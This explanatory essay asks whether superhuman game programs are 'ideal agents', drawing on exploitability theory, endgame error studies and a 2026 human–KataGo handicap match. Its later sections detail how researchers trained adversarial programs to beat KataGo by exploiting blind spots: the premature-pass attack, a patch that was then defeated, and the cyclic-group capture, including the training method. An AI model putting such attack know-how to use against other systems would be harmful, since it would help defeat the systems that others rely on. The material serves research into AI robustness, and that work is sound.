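# Exploitable blind spots in superhuman game-playing AI and what they show about ideal-agent models

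## What does it mean to treat a game program as an ideal agent?

Computer programs play chess and Go better than any human, and they also beat professionals at poker. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the 1990s. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, is strong enough that professionals use it to analyse their games. Yet these programs make errors, some of which recur in ways an opponent can learn to provoke. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker.

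Results like this matter outside games because economists forecasting a firm's prices, and writers on AI forecasting what a future machine would do, often start by assuming that the system will pick the best available action for its goal. This assumption is called the ideal-agent model. Game programs are convenient for testing it because a chess program's goal is undisputed and the result of the game shows whether the forecast was right.

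### What a game is worth

Chess, Go and two-handed poker are two-player zero-sum games, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. A strategy (many papers call it a policy) specifies a move, or a probability for each possible move, in every situation the player could face. The value v(π, σ) is the average result that a player using strategy π gets against strategy σ over many games.

Now suppose that a player has to announce a strategy in advance and the opponent may pick the most damaging reply. The best average that the player can guarantee on those terms is the value of the game, v*. It turns out to make no difference which side announces first:

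max over π of min over σ of v(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of v(π, σ) = v*

A strategy is optimal if it secures v* against every opponent. When both players use optimal strategies, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call the pair a Nash equilibrium.

Most players fall short of this, and exploitability measures by how much. The best response to π, written b(π), is the strategy that does best against π in particular; it need not be any good against anyone else. Then

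exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π))

or in words, the value of the game minus the player's result against its worst opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, compute this gap for each player and then average the two, but for judging a single program the gap itself is the number to look at.

Rock-paper-scissors provides a simple example of exploitability. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. By symmetry, the value of the game is 0, and a player can guarantee that average by throwing each shape a third of the time. Suppose a player instead throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, for an average gain of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a point a round. Always throwing rock would gain nothing on average, and always throwing scissors would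 lose a quarter of a point, so always throwing paper is the best response. Against it, the player averages −0.25 points a round, so the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

Three features of this example recur in the real cases. Against an opponent who throws each shape equally often, the rock-lover breaks even, and even a million rounds would not reveal the weakness. Average-case strength, the expected result against some stated population of opponents, can therefore look perfect in a player who has a weakness. Constant paper is a terrible strategy in general, since it loses a full point a round to constant scissors. The optimal player, who throws each shape a third of the time, gains nothing on average from the rock-lover, because optimal play guarantees against loss but often misses the gains available against a flawed opponent.

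Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so every position has a definite value (a win, a draw or a loss, given best play on both sides). This makes exploitability a rather blunt measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a worst-case opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for example by how much training it takes.

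They also have a practical reason. Finding the exact best response requires searching the whole game, and they estimate that Go has roughly 10^170 decision points. Instead, one can hold the program fixed, which turns the game into a one-player problem, and train a second program to solve it as well as possible. The second program's result is a lower bound on the first program's exploitability. No comparable method gives an upper bound in Go, because a failed attack may only mean that the search for weaknesses was not thorough enough.

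### How a modern engine picks a move

KataGo follows a design that DeepMind's AlphaZero made standard. Its core is a neural network that takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from that position.

A tree search then works on top of the network. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, in detail. It starts from the current position and grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On each pass it walks down from the top, and at each of its own turns it takes the move c with the highest score on

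average value below c + α × p(c) × √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here p(c) is the policy head's probability for the move c, S is the number of positions in the tree at or below the current one, S(c) is the same count for the move c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has hardly examined, and it shrinks as the search examines them more. At the opponent's turns, the search picks the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the search reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds the position, runs the network on it and updates the averages for the positions above it. Once the search ends, the more positions it has examined below a move, the more likely KataGo is to play that move.

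Search effort is measured in visits, each of which is one such search step. More visits mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that with no search, the KataGo network they attacked is comparable to a top-100 European player, and that at 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, each move would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

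The search averages the value head's own estimates, except where it reaches the end of the game. Searching more corrects an isolated error, because the estimates for positions a few moves later are more accurate. But if the value head's estimates are wrong for a whole class of positions, thousands of visits may just repeat the same error until the search goes deep enough to reach the consequences.

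The network learns by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play. Training adjusts the policy head to imitate the moves the search chose, and the value head to predict the winner. Since the search usually chooses better moves than the raw policy head, imitating it improves the network, which in turn improves the search. KataGo's later networks trained this way for more than 15,000 GPU-days.

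In theory, self-play should remove a program's weaknesses, because any trick that works against the program is one its copy could find and use to win. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. That guarantee depends heavily on the idealisation. A real program plays a finite number of games with a network of finite size, and it learns mostly from positions that its own style of play produces.

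### Enough Go to follow a capture

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19, or passing. Stones never move. A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it along the lines. A lone stone has four liberties away from the edge of the board and fewer at the edge. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties, so a lone pair away from the edge has six. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board.

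A player can protect a group by enclosing empty points, called eyes. A group with only one eye can still be captured, because the opponent can fill all the liberties outside and then play into the eye, taking the last liberty. This doesn't work against two separate eyes, because a stone played in either eye has no liberties of its own and leaves the other eye open. A group with two eyes is alive, and a group that can neither make two eyes nor be rescued some other way is dead, even while it is still on the board. Much of the skill in Go is judging early which groups are alive and which are dead.

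When two opposing groups, neither of which has two eyes, hem each other in, the side that fills the other's liberties first survives. In the simplest case, counting liberties is enough to tell who wins. If each group has four, the player to move wins.

A cyclic group is a connected ring of stones that encloses other stones. When enemy stones sit both inside and around the ring, it must make two eyes, break out or win a capturing race to survive. Otherwise the whole ring comes off the board, which usually decides the game. Under the computer rules that Wang and colleagues used, players score the points their stones occupy or surround, so capturing thirty stones shifts the margin by about sixty points. White also receives 6.5 points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. The game normally ends when both players pass in succession.

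### The strong form and the weak form

In its strong form, the ideal-agent model is the assumption that the program plays optimally. An early version comes from the philosopher Dennett, who asked in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. One could follow the program's instructions step by step or trace the electricity through the circuits, but the best machines had already become too complicated for either. The remaining method was to work out the "best or most rational move" and expect the machine to play it. This method assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal.

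Dennett treated optimality as a working assumption and warned that predictions based on it fail wherever the program's design is weak. He compared a chess computer to a new acquaintance, whose rationality we rate highly at first and less highly if we find flaws. He also pointed out that even if the machine does play optimally, a weaker player cannot work out the best move and so cannot reliably predict what the machine will do next.

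Treating a program as an ideal agent lets us predict the result of a game, even when we can't predict its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes this point about human players in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. A weak player trying to predict Kasparov's next move can only pick the one that looks best, and would pick the same move for an ordinary grandmaster. But because the weak player believes Kasparov is better, they give him a higher probability of winning. Similarly, a passenger may not know which way the driver will turn at the next junction but still be confident of reaching the airport.

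*Vingean uncertainty*, a page from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Someone assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make in a given position, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random from those probabilities. The forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but anyone would rather play against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, it has probably found something good and the opponent's prospects have worsened, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Treating a program as an ideal agent means assuming that its unexpected moves are probably good ones.

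The weak form drops the claim of perfection. Its original source appears to be Arbital's undated page *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, which defines an agent as efficient, relative to some observer and within some domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". Under the page's two more specific definitions, an agent is epistemically efficient if the observer cannot predict the direction of the errors in its estimates, and instrumentally efficient if it picks strategies at least as good, for its own goals, as the best the observer can think of. In a Go program, epistemic efficiency applies to the value head's estimates and instrumental efficiency to the moves.

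This idea is modeled on the stock market. Prices of heavily traded shares are often wrong, and sometimes crash, but a person who claims to know reliably which large companies will rise 10% next month is almost certainly mistaken. Arbital recommends the same suspicion towards anyone who expects a highly capable agent to choose plan X when that person can see that plan Y would serve the agent's goals better. Such a forecast is probably wrong, so the weak form is useful in forecasting even though it doesn't predict what the agent will do.

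The page says an ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as efficient, since such a person won't find a better move by studying the board. It denies that chess programs are efficient relative to humans in general, because not every move that looks like a mistake to a strong player is actually good. In the discussion below the page, a commenter objects that few arguments about superintelligence need to assume efficiency, because the systems in question are smarter than people in some ways but not all. The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument requires, but adds in passing that a machine that isn't efficient at chess must not be capable of superhuman chess either. That claim is much stronger than those on the page itself, and the Go results bear on it directly, because KataGo plays at a superhuman level yet makes errors that a person can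 predict.

The argument for expecting efficiency relies on self-correction. If a human can foresee that a superintelligence will overestimate some quantity by 10%, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and correct its estimate. This is a reasonable argument about an agent that can reflect on its own record, but it hardly applies to a Go engine with a fixed network, which keeps making the estimates it learned in training even after people have worked out what is wrong with them.

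Efficiency is also relative to the observer. In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a mediocre club player refuses to admit that an International Master is better than he is. His companion grants that other International Masters might see weaknesses in the master's play and try to exploit them, but it doesn't follow that the club player can. She adds that the better player's moves are better in most positions, not all. A program may likewise be efficient relative to a spectator but not to a specialist who has spent months with a copy of it.

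### What would count against each form

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player tries to play each move a third of the time, but the actual probabilities vary slightly from round to round in ways nobody can track. An opponent who could see these variations would profit by playing the best response each round, but no actual opponent can. These small, unpredictable errors are inconsistent with optimal play, but they don't undermine the weak form, because the forecast that the player will break even is still correct.

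A fixed preference for rock is a systematic error, meaning an error that goes the same way every time. The board-game equivalent is a blind spot, a class of positions that the program misjudges in a consistent direction. A systematic error is predictable in principle, but nobody may have noticed it, the positions may rarely arise, or the program may be so far ahead that it wins anyway.

An error becomes forecast-relevant when an observer can predict it and the prediction changes the forecast of who wins or what the program will play. If the rock-lover's opponent learns about the preference for rock, the rock-lover's expected result over a hundred rounds goes from 0 to a loss of 25 points, even though the rock-lover hasn't changed. Forecast relevance therefore depends on the opponent and the observer as well as on the program.

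The strong form, taken literally, is easy to refute. A game of Go with a komi of 6.5 points cannot end in a tie, so with best play either Black or White must win from the empty board. Even without knowing which colour wins, we can conclude that a program that has lost one game as Black and one as White, under the same rules, played suboptimally in at least one of them. The same conclusion follows if two copies of a program play each other and each colour wins some of the games. Wang and colleagues assumed before they started that KataGo must have weak spots, since optimal play is out of reach in such a complex game.

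The more interesting claim is that a program is close to optimal, meaning that its exploitability is small. Only a large loss against some opponent would count against this claim. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the value of Go averaged over the two colours is one half. An opponent who won 97% of games against the program, playing each colour equally often, would show that its average exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. By this measure the program is nearly as far from optimal as one that always resigns, which is hard to reconcile with how well it plays against everybody else. Anyone who calls a game program "close to optimal" should probably say whether they mean its worst-case or its usual performance.

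The weak form is harder to refute. An observer has to name the kind of position and the direction of the error beforehand, and be right repeatedly. A surprising loss isn't enough, even if someone can explain it afterwards, just as a market crash doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it. The error also has to be confirmed by the outcome of the game or by much deeper analysis, because the model predicts that some moves will look bad to a weaker player. Predicting the moves isn't enough either, since anyone with a copy of KataGo can run it and get a very good idea of what it will play without learning whether the move is a mistake.

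Losing to a generally stronger player is weak evidence of a specific weakness, since that player may just be finding better moves everywhere. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern in which the attacker beats the program, the program beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the attacker. A specific weakness in the program is the only easy explanation for this pattern. They also found a clear epistemic failure. In the games that KataGo lost to a capture of its cyclic group, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. A spectator who knew the attack could have predicted that this estimate would be too high.

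Before the attack became known, probably nobody could have exploited this weakness in KataGo. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues could find out, none of them had ever done so. On this one point, KataGo was efficient relative to almost every Go player alive. It stopped being so once people could read the game records, although the network had not changed.

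## How far from perfect play are the strongest programs?

Mathematicians and programmers have worked out the right move in every position of some games and many endgames. Researchers can give a program one of these positions and check whether it chooses the right move. Nobody is trying to trick the program in these tests, so the results show how often it goes wrong in ordinary play.

### Awari

Awari is a two-player board game of African origin, played with twelve pits and 48 stones. Each turn, a player empties one of their own pits and sows its stones one by one around the board. The first player to capture more than 24 stones wins. In 2000, two programs, Marvin and Softwari, played eight games against each other at the Computer Olympiad, and observers expected both to play nearly optimally.

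Two years later, *Awari Is Solved* (Romein and Bal, 2002) reported the values of all 889 billion positions in the game and showed that it is a draw with best play. Romein and Bal worked backwards from finished games, which took 51 hours on 144 processors.

Romein and Bal then checked every move in the eight games, counting a move as wrong if it gave up even one stone compared with best play. Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. Two short games had no errors. In the others, the programs made errors even while following their opening books (stored lists of prepared moves), sometimes as early as the third move. The average error was small, at 0.27 stones a move for Marvin and 0.25 for Softwari. Romein and Bal estimate that either program would lose narrowly to their database, by about 27 stones to 21, whereas a perfect player would draw.

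### Chess endings

Chess is far too large to solve in this way, but programmers have solved every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and stored the answers in databases called tablebases.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used endgame tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design and learns from games generated on volunteers' computers. They tested it on every three- and four-piece position where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They counted a move as correct if it kept the win but took longer than necessary.

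Both training and search greatly reduced mistakes. A network with little training made mistakes in about 10% of the four-piece positions without search and in 0.8% with 400 visits. The strong network made 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions at 400 visits. In a master's thesis, Haque (2021) also tested a random sample of about 830,000 positions from a harder ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen). The table gives the strong network's error rates.

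| Visits per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (one ending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.0516% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

At 1,600 visits, the error rate was about seventy times as high with five pieces as with four. The choice of ending may explain part of that increase, because Haque tested only one five-piece ending and picked it partly for its difficult positions. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and the program probably errs more often in positions too complicated to check, but three columns of data are too little to estimate how much more often.

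Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by how far away the deciding checkmate was. Without search, the network erred most at distances that few positions share, even when the mate was close. This may be because the network saw too few such positions in training, although the study didn't count how many there were in the training data. Search corrected the errors where mate was near, and all the errors that remained after 400 visits involved distant mates.

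In one surviving error, White has a pawn one square from promotion and the black rook is giving check. Two king moves win, but Leela chose a third, which only draws. Its value head rated the resulting position at 0.91 and the position after the better of the two winning moves at 0.85. Leela changed its choice after about 12,000 visits. In a five-piece position that Haque describes, the program preferred a winning move for the first 36 visits, then switched to drawing moves until about 80,000. More searching made the choice worse for a long stretch because the value head was wrong across that whole part of the tree. Yet in the longest win of the same ending, with mate 131 half-moves away, Leela picked a winning move from the start.

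*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compares Leela with Stockfish, an open-source program that pairs a much smaller network with a different kind of search. The comparison covered 17 endings of three to five pieces, with a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the winning positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%. Among the five-piece endings, both programs had the most trouble with king, bishop and knight against king and pawn, where Stockfish turned 7.5% of the draws into losses. In tests on a few of the four-piece sets, a search of 400 positions removed most of the mistakes. However, the researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, and Stockfish's rating setting weakens its play, so these figures may overstate the errors of the full-strength program.

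With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. This looks odd to a chess player, because humans rarely miss the chance to take such a pawn. But Stockfish made only 2,388 mistakes in about 932,000 winning positions, and in most of the other endings mistakes were less likely when the pawn was under attack.

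### Go endings against an exact solver

A Go board fills up as the game goes on, so the endings don't shrink to a few pieces and nobody can build a tablebase for them. However, some endings split into areas separated by safe stones. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used a solver that analyses each area individually, calculates how much a move there gains and combines the results. It can play such endings perfectly even when they last more than 60 moves.

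The hardest tests were 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Berlekamp and Wolfe. In each one, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, and usually only one or two moves keep the win. KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions, taken from games the solver had played perfectly, it scored 94% without search and 98% with 100 visits.

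More search helped surprisingly little. Husna and Müller doubled the search limit ten times, up to 102,400 visits, and the strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined. In one of the 22 problems, only one move wins, but KataGo switched between three losing moves and never estimated White's chances above 40%, when the true figure is 100%. In another problem, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but dropped it for a losing one as the search went deeper. Its estimates there were high for both winning and losing moves, so it couldn't use them to distinguish the two.

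Many of the mistakes in simple endings involved long corridors, narrow passages in which one move is worth only slightly more than another. The network hasn't learned to rank these moves and often plays a simple capture that gains a little less. For an observer with the solver, this systematic error is evidence against the weak form of the ideal-agent model, although the network loses only a fraction of a point by it.

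The solver also played KataGo from 120 of the easier positions, all winning for White. Playing White, the solver won all 120 games, while KataGo won 109 and lost 11, according to *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, slides by Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) for a talk on the whole series of studies. KataGo used only a small search. Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems are also exceptionally finely balanced, so none of these percentages applies to ordinary games, in which the leader is often several points ahead by the endgame.

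### When deeper search changes the answer

No exact solver can handle Go's opening positions, even on the small 9×9 board. KataGo's creator says in an edited interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that the largest rigorously solved board is 5×5, or possibly 5×6. In *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo*, the blogger hyu2000 compared the program's analysis with an optimal 5×5 game. The two mostly agreed, although KataGo several times ranked the best move second.

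On bigger boards, researchers can still compare a program's evaluations of the same position at different search depths. If a deeper search reverses an evaluation, at least one of the two was wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Wu has done this on a large scale by building opening books for 9×9, which are huge trees of positions with the program's estimate for each. He told Go Magic that KataGo's ordinary network wasn't good enough because it kept finding refutations of its own play, so he spent a few months training a special network on 9×9 positions, including many that KataGo had misjudged. Even so, it is easy to reach side lines where the estimate is about 70%, which means the program hasn't determined which side wins.

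The 2026 version of the books holds about 70% more data than the previous one. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the forum post announcing it, most lines that the books treat as draws remained draws, and the estimates for clearly inferior moves shifted closer to 0% or 100%. Other estimates changed a lot. One move that had looked distinctly worse became a doubtful draw, and many positions went from winning to losing. All the complete reversals seemed to lie deep in the tree, and the post reports no known refutations of major opening lines. This is only mild evidence that the program's favourite openings are sound, because a misjudgement shared by both searches would also leave the estimates stable.

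### Two stones against KataGo

Go players traditionally measure a gap in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs to make the game even. The weaker player takes Black and places these stones on the board before White's first move.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, taking a two-stone handicap. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, puts this head start at about 18 or 18.5 points. Shin had five hours per game, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Many experts had said beforehand that a single win for Shin would be a success, and some analysts thought a human might need six stones, according to The Korea Times (2026). International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reported that Shin had never beaten a program of similar strength when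 practicing with two stones.

Shin lost the first game. KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corners, and Shin later told Son, a reporter for a Seoul newspaper, that the move was perhaps a one-point mistake but had made a month of preparation useless. He held his lead into the middle of the game, then tried to split KataGo's stones with his 103rd move and fell behind in the fight. KataGo captured five stones in the corner, and Shin resigned after 245 moves with the program about 29 points ahead.

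Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves. Early on, the players followed a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves, which he knew by heart and which settled a quarter of the board. He had planned to avoid fighting, but with time left on his clock he cut a large white group in two at move 102 and was still ahead after the fight, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. In the third game he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. His chances of winning never fell below 95%, according to computer analysis.

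None of these accounts mentions a cyclic group or any other known exploit, but Shin's preparation for this particular opponent did help. Morse points out that KataGo cannot represent the possibility that a human has memorised a sequence, so it played into complications that would have been hard for someone seeing them for the first time. Shin had learned the answers from KataGo's own analysis. This gained him no points, but it left the program less of the board on which to catch up.

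Simple bookkeeping shows what the scores measure. Let h be the value of Black's head start under perfect play, and let B and W be the points that Black and White give away through errors. Then

Black's final margin = h − B + W

If h is 18.5, B − W is 14 in the second game and 7 in the third. In his best game, then, Shin gave away about seven points more than KataGo, and so at least that many in total. The score doesn't show how many points KataGo gave away. It might have given away none, or twenty while Shin gave away twenty-seven. The value of h is itself an estimate from Go programs, since nobody knows the value of the position under perfect play.

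Losing the match also doesn't show that KataGo played badly. It started both of the games it lost from a position that was almost certainly losing, and a perfect player would lose from there too if the opponent made few enough errors. To win, White has to provoke mistakes, and optimal play may not provoke many. Shin said the program's weakness was being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. KataGo has a handicap mode, which Morse says came from training games between a copy with a deep search and a copy with a shallow one. In this mode it plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will probably fail to punish. The organisers had apparently turned down some of these features, and Morse thinks this helps explain the size of Shin's last win.

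Three games is also a very small sample. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about a fifth of the time. Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, wins roughly 90% of its online games when it gives professionals two stones, but those are casual games at a minute a move. Shin told reporters that he still couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones, according to The Korea Times.

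The match suggests that the best human, with plenty of time, is within two or three stones of KataGo at 20 seconds a move, which is closer than many people believed. People can only guess how far KataGo is from perfect play. In *Strength as error distribution*, a discussion on a Go forum, one player guesses that top programs lose about ten points per game, and another replies that this seems too low. The second player adds that the figure depends on thinking time, because programs get stronger with more of it.

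### Why these errors seldom change a forecast

A mistake often doesn't change the result, because a player who is five points ahead can lose half a point several times and still win. On 125 of their easier positions, Husna and Müller tested whether KataGo found the most valuable move and whether it found any winning move. With 100 visits, it found the most valuable move 85% of the time and a winning move 97.6% of the time.

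Even an error that turns a won position into a drawn or lost one helps only an opponent who replies correctly and keeps doing so. In the deciding last game of the awari match at the Olympiad, Marvin made 13 wrong moves and still won. Softwari drew level three times but made another mistake each time. The win gave Marvin the match, 4.5 to 3.5, although it was the less accurate program. The solver that beat KataGo 11 times never makes such mistakes, but it works only on boards that split into separate areas.

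A forecast of who wins depends mostly on the difference between the players' errors. Suppose a program gives away ten points a game and an amateur gives away a hundred. The program should win by about 90 points. If we wrongly assume it plays perfectly, we forecast a win by 100 points and still name the right winner. When two programs are equally strong, the forecast is close to even whether or not both make mistakes, unless someone can tell which of them will err next.

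In a few of the positions above, the program's mistakes can be predicted. An observer with the exact solver can predict that KataGo will lose certain won endings, and a chess player with a tablebase can find positions that Leela will spoil. To use this knowledge in a real game, an opponent would have to reach one of those positions against a program that is usually well ahead by then, and in Go would also have to keep the score within half a point. The cyclic attack on KataGo is far more damaging because the attacker can create the misjudged position on purpose, and KataGo loses a whole group of stones through the error.

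## How does a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack by training a program solely to beat KataGo. They call this program the adversary and KataGo the victim. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so beating it would suggest that many other systems have weaknesses too.

### Training the attacker

The victim was a copy of KataGo that did not learn during the attack. It used the strongest network with a reliable rating at the time. The adversary could win only by playing legal moves. The researchers let themselves run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but not use its weights (the learned numbers inside the network). Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

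The researchers tracked both the attack's win rate and how much computing power it used, to rule out the possibility that they had simply trained a better Go player.

The adversary follows KataGo's design, but its network is much smaller (6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40) and started from random weights. It trained by playing against KataGo and learned only from its own turns, rather than from both sides' moves as in self-play. This was because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

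The search also had to change, because KataGo's search models the opponent as always making the strongest reply and so misses moves that work only because the victim will answer them badly. Wang and colleagues replaced it with adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS). At the victim's turns, A-MCTS samples a move from the policy head of the victim's network. At the adversary's turns, it uses the usual formula, except that the averages leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move.

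Suppose the adversary is considering a trap. One reply refutes it and wins the game for the victim, and every other reply loses. If the victim's policy head gives the refutation a probability of 5%, an ordinary search that has found the refutation rates the trap at 0. A-MCTS rates it at

0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

and the adversary sets the trap. Against a player who sees the refutation, the same move simply loses, which helps explain why the adversary does so badly against people.

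Drawing replies from the policy head exactly models a victim that doesn't search, but underestimates the strength of one that does. The researchers also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns. Against a victim using 4,096 visits, this multiplies the computation needed for the adversary's search by about 4,096, so they trained their adversaries with the policy-head version.

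An adversary network that starts with random weights loses almost every game against KataGo, so at first it has hardly any wins to learn from. KataGo's training method helps because it also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end. The adversary could learn these even from lost games. The researchers also trained it against a curriculum of gradually stronger victims. KataGo's developers have published networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early network and advance once it was winning more than half its games.

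Timbers and colleagues were developing a similar method at the same time. Their attacker won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero using 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this copy's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and a slightly superhuman level, so the result left open whether the method would work against a program clearly stronger than any human.

### The premature pass

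The first adversary trained only against victims that didn't search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Its training used 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, equivalent to about 20 days on one V100 data-centre graphics processor.

*Pass attack*, a page on the research team's website, describes how these games go. The adversary builds a small territory in one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters some weak stones there. KataGo could capture most of them and win easily, but it passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game with the adversary ahead on points.

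The adversary is ahead because of how the researchers scored the games. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without that agreement. Under these rules, almost every stone left on the board counts as alive, and an empty area scores for a player only if it touches none of the other player's stones. The adversary's corner therefore counts in full, but much of KataGo's far larger area counts for neither side because the adversary's stones are still in it.

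In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the other three by not passing. After its final move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and it predicted a win by about 134 points on average, when it was actually one pass away from losing by about 86. The adversary's small network estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, close to its true win rate of 98.8%, which shows that a network can learn to evaluate these positions even though KataGo's had not.

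Many Go players found this unimpressive. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several commenters pointed out that KataGo would have won these games under any rules that people use. One praised KataGo for playing the game that humans care about. Another wrote that they could just as well announce that five stones in a row wins, and then beat KataGo at that.

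Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. It trained on many variants of the rules, and its network receives the current variant as an input. The variant in these tests was at least as common in training as any other. They had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents.

KataGo would have lost the published example under its training rules too, although one detail of those rules seemed to support the objectors. The rules didn't require KataGo to capture enemy stones inside its territory if the surrounding group was pass-alive, meaning that the opponent could never capture the group even if its owner passed on every turn. In the example, KataGo's surrounding stones were not that secure. Commenters also noticed that KataGo stops passing in these positions when given a little more search, which would not have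 helped if it had simply been playing by different rules. One objector then withdrew the claim and agreed that KataGo was playing badly in unfamiliar positions.

A harder objection to answer is that the policy head only suggests moves for the search to examine, so it doesn't need to be right by itself. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion compared the policy head to a tired driver's reflexes on a road full of child-sized dummies, a few of which are real children. An attentive driver would look twice, and KataGo's search similarly checks the policy head's suggestions.

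The test results support this objection. The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, also claimed a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. According to the LessWrong discussion, KataGo's creator David Wu couldn't reproduce this, and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. For a later version, Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with settings closer to real matches. The adversary won 15% of its games when KataGo used 8 visits of search. With a perfect model of KataGo's search, it won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. It could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more, and they estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128. The pass attack is therefore good evidence of a weakness in the network when it plays without search, but it doesn't show that a superhuman program has the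 same weakness.

### Blocking the pass and attacking again

The researchers then changed the victim's code so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. This barely affected its strength. With 2,048 visits each, the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. The pass attack lost all 1,000 test games against the patched program.

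The patch created a new weakness. Sometimes two opposing groups reach a standoff, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. Late in the game, the only way to do that may be to pass, which the patch forbids. In a separate training run, another adversary learned to beat the patched program by setting up these standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched one. Researchers therefore had to test any new attack on unpatched KataGo too, in case it worked only because of the patch.

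The curriculum for the main attack on the patched victim had 28 stages. It began with a small, early KataGo network, moved through progressively stronger ones without search, and then increased the strongest network's search in steps up to 131,072 visits. This training produced the cyclic adversary, which wins by capturing a ring of the victim's stones. It won all 1,048 games when the patched victim played without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when that victim used 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits, so its success doesn't depend on the patch. It still won most of its games when the victim searched much more deeply.

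Training the cyclic adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Most of that compute went to running the victim's searches. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the patched victim with 4,096 visits. The full adversary trained on about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

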